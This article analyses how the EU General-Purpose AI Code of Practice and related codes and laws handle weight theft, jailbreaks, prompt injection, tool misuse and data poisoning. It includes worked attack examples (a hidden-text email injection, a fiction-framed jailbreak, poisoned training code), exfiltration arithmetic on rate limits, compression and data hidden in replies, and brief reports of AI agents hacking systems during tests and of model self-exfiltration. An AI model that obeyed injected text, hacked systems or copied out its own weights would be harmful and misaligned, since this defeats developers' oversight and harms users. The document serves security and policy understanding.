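# Which security threats frontier AI codes of practice cover, from weight theft to prompt injection and agents' use of tools

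## The codes, the laws behind them and the threats in question

A code of practice for frontier AI sets out how developers of the most capable AI models should manage the dangers those models pose. Most codes are voluntary, though some are based on binding laws. Security makes up a large part of them because a capable model is worth stealing, and an attacker who cannot steal it may still turn it against its users.

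Independent experts drafted the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, dated 10 July 2025, to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright concern every company that supplies such models. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the EU Code" from here on) concerns only the few that supply the most advanced ones. Britain, the European standards body ETSI and three American states have issued their own instruments, and the large developers have written internal frameworks.

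These texts differ widely in the threats they cover. The EU Code contains detailed controls against model theft but never uses the phrase "prompt injection". The British code and the ETSI standard both name that attack. Much of the difference depends on whether a text regulates the model or the product around it.

### The threats

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of the developer's secure storage. The weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. For example, an intruder might trick an engineer into giving up a password, log in to the company's servers and download the weights. The thief would still have the model even if the developer then changed every password, and could run it without monitoring and remove its safeguards by further training. When the model itself copies or transfers its weights, this is called self-exfiltration.

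A jailbreak is input with which a user gets a model to break its own rules, without stealing its weights. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent might explain it when the user asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist teaches an apprentice.

In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. An attacker plants text in material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model treats the text as instructions. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message contains an order, in white letters on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Some writers call this *indirect* prompt injection and use "prompt injection"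 for jailbreaks too, so a rule against "prompt injection" can mean either.

Tool misuse is any harmful or unauthorised use of tools by an AI agent. Agents are AI systems that act on their surroundings over several steps, through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. An attacker can cause the misuse, often by prompt injection, but a model can also misuse tools without an attacker. According to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed a rogue attack by one of its own agents.

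Data poisoning corrupts the data a model is trained on. An attacker who knows that a developer collects code from public repositories might upload hundreds of files in which the same harmless-looking comment always precedes a security flaw. A model that learns the pattern will reproduce the flaw whenever the comment appears. The attacker finishes this work months before customers first use the model, and the flaw affects every product built on it.

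### Models and systems

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its published answers to common questions that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a model (the weights) with a chat window, filters, a search function and a memory of past conversations.

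An agent is typically both, since it contains at least one general-purpose model and has some form of interface. The Act has no separate category for agents. The Commission considers the two existing definitions sufficient to cover them, but describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

The distinction matters for security because some threats mainly concern the model and others the system built around it. Weight theft requires only a model, and the file is as exposed before a product launch as after. Data poisoning also mostly affects the model, during training. Jailbreaks involve both, since developers train refusals into the weights but the filters that screen questions and answers belong to the system. Prompt injection hardly exists without a system. A model alone can't open web pages, so other software has to fetch the hostile text and pass it to the model, and the harm then depends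 on what that software lets the model do next. Tool misuse depends largely on permissions, and the company that grants them is often not the one that trained the model. A code addressed only to model developers can therefore demand very strong protection for the weights and still barely affect the booking assistant that a travel agency has built on the model.

The EU Code applies to model developers. In recital (b) of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues confine the chapter to providers of the most advanced models "and not AI systems". The same recital loosens this restriction by having signatories, the developers that have signed, recognise that their work on risk should also cover the system architecture, the other software into which a model may be integrated, and the computing resources available when it runs. They should consider these "as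 reasonably foreseeable", because they can affect whether safety and security measures work.

How far this extends is debatable. A developer that sells its model with a browsing tool can hardly claim that it did not foresee hostile web pages. It is much less clear that the developer must foresee what its customers' customers will connect the model to. A recital is also a principle for interpreting the commitments, not a control that an engineer can implement or an inspector can check.

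The AI Act imposes a cybersecurity duty on AI systems only if it classes them as high-risk, as it does with certain uses in employment and law enforcement. An ordinary office agent that reads email and books meetings may never count as high-risk. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's site, requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection could plausibly count as such an input. After a package of amendments, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems generally and from 2 August 2028 to those inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

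Companies also have an interest in where the line between a model and a system is drawn. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the case of Clearview AI, an American firm whose facial recognition system drew on up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, Clearview argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, technically separate from the database. The firm kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ, as the paper acknowledges. Still, a developer facing a security rule could try the same argument about a model and the tools around it.

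### From Article 55 to the EU Code

Paragraph 1(d) of the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, legally requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model is presumed to carry this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission is reviewing that threshold.

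A model can be classed as carrying systemic risk because of its training compute or because the Commission designates it. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that designation. A model may therefore come under Article 55 because it makes a powerful agent, but the security duty that the article places on its provider mentions only the model and its hardware, not its tools.

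The article does not say what counts as "adequate", but *Recital 115*, on the European Commission's site, says providers should consider accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through measures such as access controls. *Recital 114*, on the same site, says the duty applies whether the provider supplies the model alone or in a system or product.

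The EU Code splits the recital's list between two commitments. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which govern how a model behaves and how people use it. Jailbreaking, which "circumvention of safety measures" seems to describe, belongs under this commitment. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which protect the model and its infrastructure against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Signatories write a Security Goal, a statement of the attackers they intend to stop, only for security mitigations.

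Signing the code is voluntary. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. However, according to the drafters' statement of objectives, following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal obligations.

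The advantage of signing the EU Code is mostly practical. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the code. A company that doesn't sign must report its measures and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis against the code, so in effect the code is a standard for non-signatories too. Such a company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

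The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives a deadline of 2 August 2027. The Commission cited the cybersecurity measures of Commitment 6 as an example of work that takes time, and promised to treat signatories that had not finished such work as acting in good faith. It set no end date for this promise.

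Under *Article 101*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, the maximum is EUR 600 million. When it sets the amount, the Commission must take into account commitments made in codes of practice (Springlex, *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

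Within weeks of gaining new powers, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. They went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other concerned safety and security, including how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, told dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). A request is only a first step, and these have led to no fines so far.

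### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as it had said it would (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

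Meta is not on the list, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, calls it the notable exception among the leading Western laboratories. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent. Article 55 still binds all three companies for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market.

The security commitments apply to fewer providers than the list of 21 signatories suggests. The Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers, and many of the signatories are smaller firms. A provider that has no systemic-risk model and no plan to build one may still sign the chapter, and is then expected to specify which of its models the measures will cover. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

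### The other instruments

The UK government issued its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (the UK Code) half a year before the EU issued its own code. ETSI then based a European standard, EN 304 223, on the UK Code. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Unlike the codes, these laws bind the developers they cover. Developers' own frameworks are company policies for handling the risks of increasingly capable models.

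| Instrument | Date | Status | Who it covers | Model or system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with a binding duty | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model; system architecture "as reasonably foreseeable" |
| UK Code | January 2025 | Voluntary | Developers, system operators and data custodians | System, including its model |
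| ETSI EN 304 223 | December 2025 | Voluntary standard | Same groups as the UK Code | System, including its model |
| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 | Binding | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Model |
| New York: RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in force January 2027 | Binding | Large frontier developers | Model |
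| Illinois: frontier AI law | 2026 | Binding | Large frontier developers | Model |
| Developers' own frameworks | From 2023 | Company policy | The developer that writes it | Mainly the model |

The frameworks in the last row are not entirely private, because Commitment 1 of the EU Code obliges each signatory to adopt a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework and give the AI Office unredacted access to it within five business days of confirming it. Companies have started to present their existing practices in those terms. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the code.

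A large American developer may thus be subject to the EU Code, state law and its own framework for the same model. A travel agency that turns that model into a booking agent has signed none of these and trains no frontier model. Of the instruments in the table, only the UK Code and the ETSI standard are addressed to companies like it, and both are voluntary.

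## Which attackers the EU Code expects providers to stop

Measure 6.1 of the EU Code requires every signatory's Security Goal to cover non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors". The glossary defines "including", the word that introduces this list, as marking a minimum, so a signatory may add attackers but may not drop any of these groups. Signatories must also take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of their models.

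Measure 6.2 then requires signatories to implement mitigations that meet the goal. A company that names a stronger attacker must build stronger defences and report on them to the AI Office, so it has a reason to set its goal no higher than the minimum.

### The attacker in the glossary

The glossary defines "non-state external threats" as hostile operations by non-state actors roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million in total on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target organisation.

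An established ransomware gang would fit the definition. It might pay EUR 200,000 for an unpublished software flaw, send false job offers to a signatory's engineers for a few months and route the stolen files through servers it already controls. If the gang bribed one of the signatory's administrators, the administrator would count as an insider threat, a category the glossary defines separately and that also includes AI models. A gang with 30 members and EUR 5 million would exceed the definition's limits, so the signatory would have to plan for it only as an "other expected" actor.

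The definition includes figures for people, months and euros but doesn't mention the tools attackers use. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that AI's growing capabilities help attackers find vulnerabilities and launch or scale attacks. Ten professionals with good AI agents can probably do more now than ten could when the drafters chose that number in 2025, but the glossary's figures stay the same.

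### RAND's levels and the third draft

The glossary's attacker closely resembles one from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and set out five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3, for example, can probably withstand attackers up to OC3. The report covers 38 ways of attacking, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

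| RAND category | Attackers | Matching level | Place in Measure 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | SL1 | Weaker than the minimum |
| OC2 | Lone professionals looking for opportunities | SL2 | Weaker than the minimum |
| OC3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | SL3 | Roughly the "non-state external" and "insider" threats |
| OC4 | Ordinary operations of the leading cyber powers | SL4 | Not named; disputed |
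| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the leading cyber powers | SL5 | Not named; disputed |

The code's minimum for outside attackers thus corresponds to SL3, and the two levels above it cover states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the highest category as comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. Such a group spends years and up to $1 billion on an operation, with access that a state has built up over decades. It has a hundred times as many people as the group in the glossary's definition and roughly a thousand times the money.

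The third draft of the code, from March 2025, appears to have used RAND's levels explicitly. METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published two versions of an example framework for developers, one based on the third draft and the other on the final code. In the older version, METR required security mitigations "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals", with higher requirements for models that posed greater risks. In the newer version, from August 2025, METR replaced the SL3 minimum with protection against threat actors. METR cautions that its example may not follow the code in every respect, so the example is good evidence that the code changed but may not match the draft's exact wording.

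The final code mentions RAND's report only in Measure 7.3, which requires signatories to tell the AI Office how their mitigations meet the Security Goal and how far they align with international standards or with guidance such as RAND's. The minimum security requirement barely changed, because the glossary kept an SL3 attacker under another name. The requirements above that minimum changed more. Signatories must still describe in their frameworks what mitigations they would need at each tier of systemic risk, but they now design those steps themselves.

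### Whether signatories must defend against states

The EU Code does not expressly require providers to resist attacks by states. Any such duty would have to come from the phrase "other expected threat actors", which can be read in two ways.

The broader reading most obviously covers states. Measure 6.1 already lists non-state outsiders and insiders, so the remaining words would add little if they excluded governments. Whether an attacker is "expected" is then a question of fact. If there is good evidence that an intelligence service would try to steal a particular model, the provider has to name that service's operations in its goal. Recital (i) supports this reading, since it directs signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Commitment 6 also requires the risks from model theft to be acceptable, and makes no exception for theft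 by governments.

Under the narrower reading, each signatory decides which attackers it expects. The drafters specified the non-state attacker's team size and budget but didn't define a state attacker, which would be a strange omission if resisting one were compulsory. The disputed words would still have meaning if they excluded states, since they could refer to the 30-member gang or to a rival company. The drafters also had RAND's scale available and could have asked for SL4 if they wanted it. Recital (c) adds that mitigation should be proportionate to the risks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats the chapter as a minimum standard of practice, which fits a minimum of SL3 better than a general duty to defeat intelligence agencies.

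The broader reading is more convincing on whether a leading developer may ignore state attackers altogether. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard specifically to defend against such attackers. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing, though they note that contributing doesn't imply endorsement. Even so, a company whose security leaders help plan for state attacks would struggle to convince the AI Office that it doesn't expect any.

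However, naming states does not settle how much security is enough. A signatory could promise to withstand a state's ordinary operations but exclude its top-priority ones, or name only states with modest cyber forces. Measure 6.1 would not clearly rule out either approach. The most defensible interpretation is therefore that leading developers must address states in their Security Goals but have no fixed duty to reach SL4 or SL5. The AI Office could narrow the dispute through its guidance on the AI Act, because recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the chapter in line with that guidance.

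### The case for a higher bar, and its cost

Measure 6.1 ties the security goal to what models can do now and what their developers expect them to do, so the case for including states among the attackers grows with each generation of models. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company close to fully automating AI research. The value of its best model would come increasingly from the research it does inside the company rather than from sales to customers. States would have strong incentives to steal such a model or to stop a rival from having it. OpenAI has announced that it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and a signatory with such a plan can hardly leave it out when assessing its models' "expected capabilities".

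Thiergart and colleagues point out that secure buildings, special hardware and trained organisations take years to prepare, which strengthens the argument. Measure 6.2 allows signatories to introduce mitigations in stages as capabilities increase. But if a developer waited until its model could run a research programme before ordering a shielded data centre, the model would spend years in an ordinary one, just when it was most worth stealing. To stage mitigations sensibly, the developer has to start before the capability arrives.

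Gekker and colleagues interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society and held an expert workshop to rank priorities. They conclude that AI laboratories face threats from states that no single company can address. They want governments to share classified intelligence with the laboratories and to invest in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially. Their top-ranked priority is a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

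Three of these authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories. The paper recommends public-private partnerships and discloses that the company could profit from them. The point about feasibility still holds. Thiergart and colleagues, who want more security, aim only to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so signatories would immediately be in breach if the EU Code required it today.

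Cost is a much better argument against requiring SL5 immediately than against planning for state attackers at all. A company can start vetting staff and negotiating with chip makers long before it builds anything, and a Security Goal could set dates for these steps.

### What resisting a state would demand

The SL5 Standard is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force wants laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

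The developer's network would not connect to any outside network. Inside it, sealed zones called Weight Enclaves would contain the machines with direct access to the weights. Each enclave would occupy a single facility and run only code that the developer had tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would stop a thief who had defeated everything else. For instance, copying one terabyte of weights at 100 kilobytes a second would take almost four months.

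The buildings would follow the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle classified information. These include shielding against electromagnetic leaks and double-door entrances that control access. Employees in the most sensitive jobs would undergo extensive vetting, including interviews with them and their references, and would enter protected areas in pairs. By comparison, the EU Code's list of controls includes background checks and restricted access to data centres, but not isolated networks or shielded rooms.

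Some of the necessary equipment doesn't exist yet, such as AI chips that protect a model even after an attacker has taken over the host computer or gained physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for. New security features take years to develop, so laboratories would need to influence chip designs well in advance.

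This level of isolation would also change how a company works. Any transfer too large for an enclave's outbound bandwidth limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* covers the narrower task of running a finished model under SL5 protection, and even that design has limited connectivity and fixed software. A laboratory that updates its products every few weeks would find that hard to accept.

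Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against states. A state could also steal the methods behind a model instead of its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to attack such knowledge. Some involve only a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which bandwidth limits can't prevent.

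### When an open model ends the duty

Commitment 6 exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, probably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. The exemption covers the entire commitment, including the Security Goal and the protection against insiders, but the safety mitigations of Commitment 5 still apply. The exemption is part of how the code defines adequate security and does not appear in Article 55 of the AI Act.

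How long the duties last therefore depends on competitors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. With a four-month lag, the duties on a leading closed model released on 1 June 2026 would lapse around 1 October.

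That date is probably too early. Epoch AI treated an open model as having caught up once it beat the closed one in at least 5% of statistical resamples. A closed model that still won in the other 95% would not normally be called inferior. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months, which would move the date in the example to 1 December. Both figures are averages, measured back from the best open model on each day, so the wait for a particular closed model can be much shorter or longer, as Epoch AI's scores for two of them show.

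| Closed model | Score | Open model that overtook it | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025) | 143.37 | Qwen3-235B (25 July 2025) | 145.81 | About 2 months |
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 150.00 | Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) | 151.60 | About 8.5 months |

If this index were the test, OpenAI's duties for GPT-5 would have lapsed by 20 April 2026 at the latest. Anthropic has until August 2027 to comply for Claude Opus 4, because the model was on the market before August 2025, but on these scores the exemption would have applied two years before that deadline. The margins are also small. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 are 1.6 points apart, which could be noise, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5 runs from about 146 to 158 and overlaps almost completely with Kimi's.

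The code doesn't name this index or any other, and the choice of index affects how large the gap appears. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. *How far behind are open models*, however, gives evidence that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI cautions that its own estimate may also be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, adds that standard evaluations run models in simple setups without the coding software that developers train them to use.

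The code also doesn't specify which capabilities count when comparing a model with open ones. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, compared with four months on the general index. A closed model could therefore be worse than an open one overall but still better at hacking. Since Commitment 6 exists to limit systemic risk, it would make sense to compare each dangerous capability separately and exempt the model only if it is inferior on all of them. The word "inferior" alone doesn't require providers to do that.

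Commitment 6 sets no benchmark, safety margin or procedure for claiming its exemption. Appendix 2.2 of the Code is stricter. It lets signatories reduce some of their evaluation work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but they must run relevant benchmarks, show that every score is equal or lower apart from negligible or harmless differences, and add a safety margin for uncertainty.

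It is also unclear which open models can trigger the exemption. The glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations of training compute. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5 and 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two prominent open models. Under a literal reading, neither could trigger the exemption unless it was classed as carrying systemic risk on other grounds. That reading would make the security duties last longer, but it fits badly with the exemption's apparent purpose, because a thief can download these models whatever their legal class.

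Finally, the glossary says that such comparisons concern a single version of each model, but doesn't specify which one. A provider might test the version it sells, with its safeguards and restricted tools, and find it inferior to an open rival. But a thief who took the weights, removed the safeguards and added tools might end up with something better than the open model.

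## Controls against the theft of model weights

A Security Goal specifies only the attackers. Appendix 4 of the EU Code lists the controls that should stop them, and most of those that protect the weights are in Appendices 4.1 to 4.3. Samwald and colleagues wrote each entry as an objective and a measure that serves it. For example, the measure for preventing unauthorised copying is to manage access and raise alerts.

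Suppose a developer has just trained a model with one terabyte of weights, and a criminal gang like the one in the glossary wants a copy. Over the following months, the developer will store the weights, move them between data centres, and load them into the memory of AI chips to answer requests from staff and customers. The gang could steal the weights if protection fails at any one of these points.

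### Getting into the network

Appendix 4.1 lists ordinary corporate security measures. Signatories must use multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second check, such as a code from a phone), enforce strong passwords and restrict account sharing. The list also includes 802.1X, a standard under which a device must identify itself before it can connect to the network, and "zero trust" architecture, in which systems check every request, even those from inside the company. Signatories must filter email for phishing, set rules for USB sticks and other removable media, and update their software regularly.

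If a gang steals an engineer's password through a fake login page, multi-factor authentication still requires the code from her phone. If the gang tricks her into revealing the code too, zero trust limits it to the systems she is allowed to use. But software updates fix only the flaws the maker knows about, and a gang with EUR 1 million can buy an exploit for a flaw the maker doesn't know about.

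Attackers can also get in by uploading malicious datasets, which email filters and login codes do little to stop. This happened in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, the attacker uploaded a dataset that exploited flaws in the company's data-processing software, then collected credentials and moved into other internal systems, all within one weekend.

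### In storage and on the move

The first control in Appendix 4.2 is a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores weights. A developer may have dozens of copies, including backups and checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training). A registry doesn't prevent theft by itself, but a developer can't encrypt, monitor or delete a copy it has forgotten. The registry's main weakness is that staff may fail to record a copy, such as a checkpoint that an engineer puts on a test server to investigate a bug.

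Signatories must also manage access on all devices that store weights, with alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device (one that the company's IT department doesn't control). These alerts would catch an employee who copies the file to a private laptop, but might miss a thief who first moves it to another company machine. The stated objective is to prevent copying, but an alert only reports it, so someone has to be on duty to respond.

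The appendix requires developers to encrypt weights in transport and storage with at least 256-bit security. A gang that steals a drive or taps the line between two data centres can't read the data without the key, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to guess. The keys must be on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that can use a key without revealing it to the rest of the computer. A developer can also set the TPM to withhold the key if the computer has started with altered software.

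Encryption fails when an attacker controls a machine that has permission to decrypt the weights. The attacker doesn't need to break the key or copy it from the TPM, because the machine will decrypt the weights as it normally does. Signatories must ensure that weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", which leaves unclear whether "always" or "as appropriate" takes precedence when encryption is inconvenient.

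### In memory

Ordinary hardware can't run a model while its weights are encrypted. Signatories may decrypt them only for legitimate use and only to non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so no readable copy is left on a disk for a later intruder to find. However, a commercial model runs day and night, so its readable weights are in some machine's memory almost all the time.

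Confidential computing helps protect model weights while they are in use. The processor sets up a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory it isolates and encrypts so that even an administrator of the machine can't read it. The hardware also produces signed proof of which software is running inside, a process called attestation. The developer's key server checks this proof before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. An attacker who has taken over the host computer should still see only encrypted data.

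Attestation proves which software is running but not that the software is free of flaws. Thiergart and colleagues also found gaps in the hardware's protection, notably against physical attacks. Appendix 4.2 partly addresses physical attacks by limiting data centre access to people who need to be there and requiring regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices. A developer that rents its data centres must get the landlord to commit to the same measures.

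Signatories need to implement confidential computing only "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so the phrase doesn't make the control optional, but a developer whose chips don't support confidential computing could argue that it isn't suitable yet. This matters because no other control in Appendix 4.2 addresses an intruder who already controls the machine where the model runs.

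### Through the interfaces

Some software must be able to reach the weights so that researchers can test the model and engineers can repair it. Appendix 4.3 requires signatories to explicitly authorise each program and person with this access, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and review these authorisations at least every six months. Signatories must also have a security team review the interfaces to the weights for flaws and leaks, or use automated reviews at least as strict as those for their other sensitive code. They must limit how many people can reach the weights through an interface without these protections.

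With six months between checks, a researcher who changes teams the week after one could keep her access for most of that period, and so could anyone who had stolen her account. Anthropic uses two-party authorisation, which the appendices don't list. It requires a second person to approve certain actions, so one stolen account is not enough to carry them out.

### Slowing the weights down

Appendix 4.3 also requires signatories to harden interfaces against exfiltration "using methods such as output rate limiting". A rate limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever the method. The cap still helps after the other controls have failed, as long as the intruder can't switch it off or carry a drive out of the building.

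Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, so that its weights take up about 1 terabyte. Copying them out would take about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second, or about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second. The developer would have that long to notice the transfer, recognise it as theft and stop it. Stopping it even on the last day would help, because part of a model is probably worth far less than all of it.

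*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developer has the same chance, *p*, of noticing the theft each day. The thief's chance of finishing unnoticed after *T* days is then (1 − *p*)^*T*. To hold that chance to 5%, *p* has to be about 23% if the transfer takes 11.6 days, but only 2.6% if it takes 116 days.

These numbers are for a thief who sends the file at full size. A thief can also shrink the weights before sending them, then recover most of the lost performance with further training. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, or about 14-fold. After retraining, it scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. The weights in the example are already at 8 bits, so the same technique would shrink them about 7-fold.

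| Rate limit | What the thief sends | Time needed | Daily chance of detection that stops 95% of thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | Full weights (1 TB) | 11.6 days | 23% |
| 1 MB per second | Compressed weights | 1.7 days | 83% |
| 100 KB per second | Full weights (1 TB) | 116 days | 2.6% |
| 100 KB per second | Compressed weights | 17 days | 16% |

At the higher limit, compression cuts the time needed to steal the weights from more than a week to a weekend or less. It is unclear whether a frontier model would still perform well after that much compression. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 7 billion parameters to a similar degree, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although they gave it much less retraining. They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, but didn't run full evaluations on the largest one they tried. A developer still takes a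 risk if it bases its limit on the size of the uncompressed file.

The type of product also affects how quickly a thief could steal the weights. Brown and colleagues modelled a theft from a service about the size of GPT-4, in which the thief hides the weights in ordinary replies to users. With the highest values they considered for the thief's accounts and hidden data, their formula gives about 6,000 days to steal the uncompressed weights if the service produces only text. If each user also receives one image a day, the theft takes about 118 days, because images carry far more data. With the 32-fold compression they assume, it then takes less than four days. A company that adds pictures or video to its chatbot may therefore make its weights easier to steal, even if its security settings stay the same.

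### Making room for customers

The limits in the example would be hard to keep at a busy data centre. One megabyte a second is about 86 gigabytes a day, but providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day through to serve their users, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). At 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief who could use all of the traffic would take the terabyte in about a day.

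Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the content of outgoing data as well as its volume. A separate, trusted server repeats the model's calculations with the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's otherwise random choice of words, and compares the result with the reply. A thief who hides data in a reply has to change some words, and the comparison exposes the changes. The same model can give slightly different replies on different runs, even with the same seed, which leaves a little room to hide data. On a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues cut that room to under 0.5% of the traffic, so a theft that would take one day without the check would take more than 200 days. They tested only models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, so the method remains unproven on the much larger models that the EU Code covers.

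*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text compresses better than weights do, so a developer that compresses its replies can lower the limit on outgoing data and still serve the same number of people. The paper also suggests having the strongest model give only very short answers to questions from a weaker "gateway" model, which would write the full text. That would allow a very strict limit around the strongest weights, but customers would never use the best model directly.

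Anthropic limits outbound traffic and says its systems can block suspicious transfers when they detect unusual bandwidth use. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, the company expected to lower these limits "over time" until it would be very difficult to remove the weights before detection, but it didn't claim to have reached that point.

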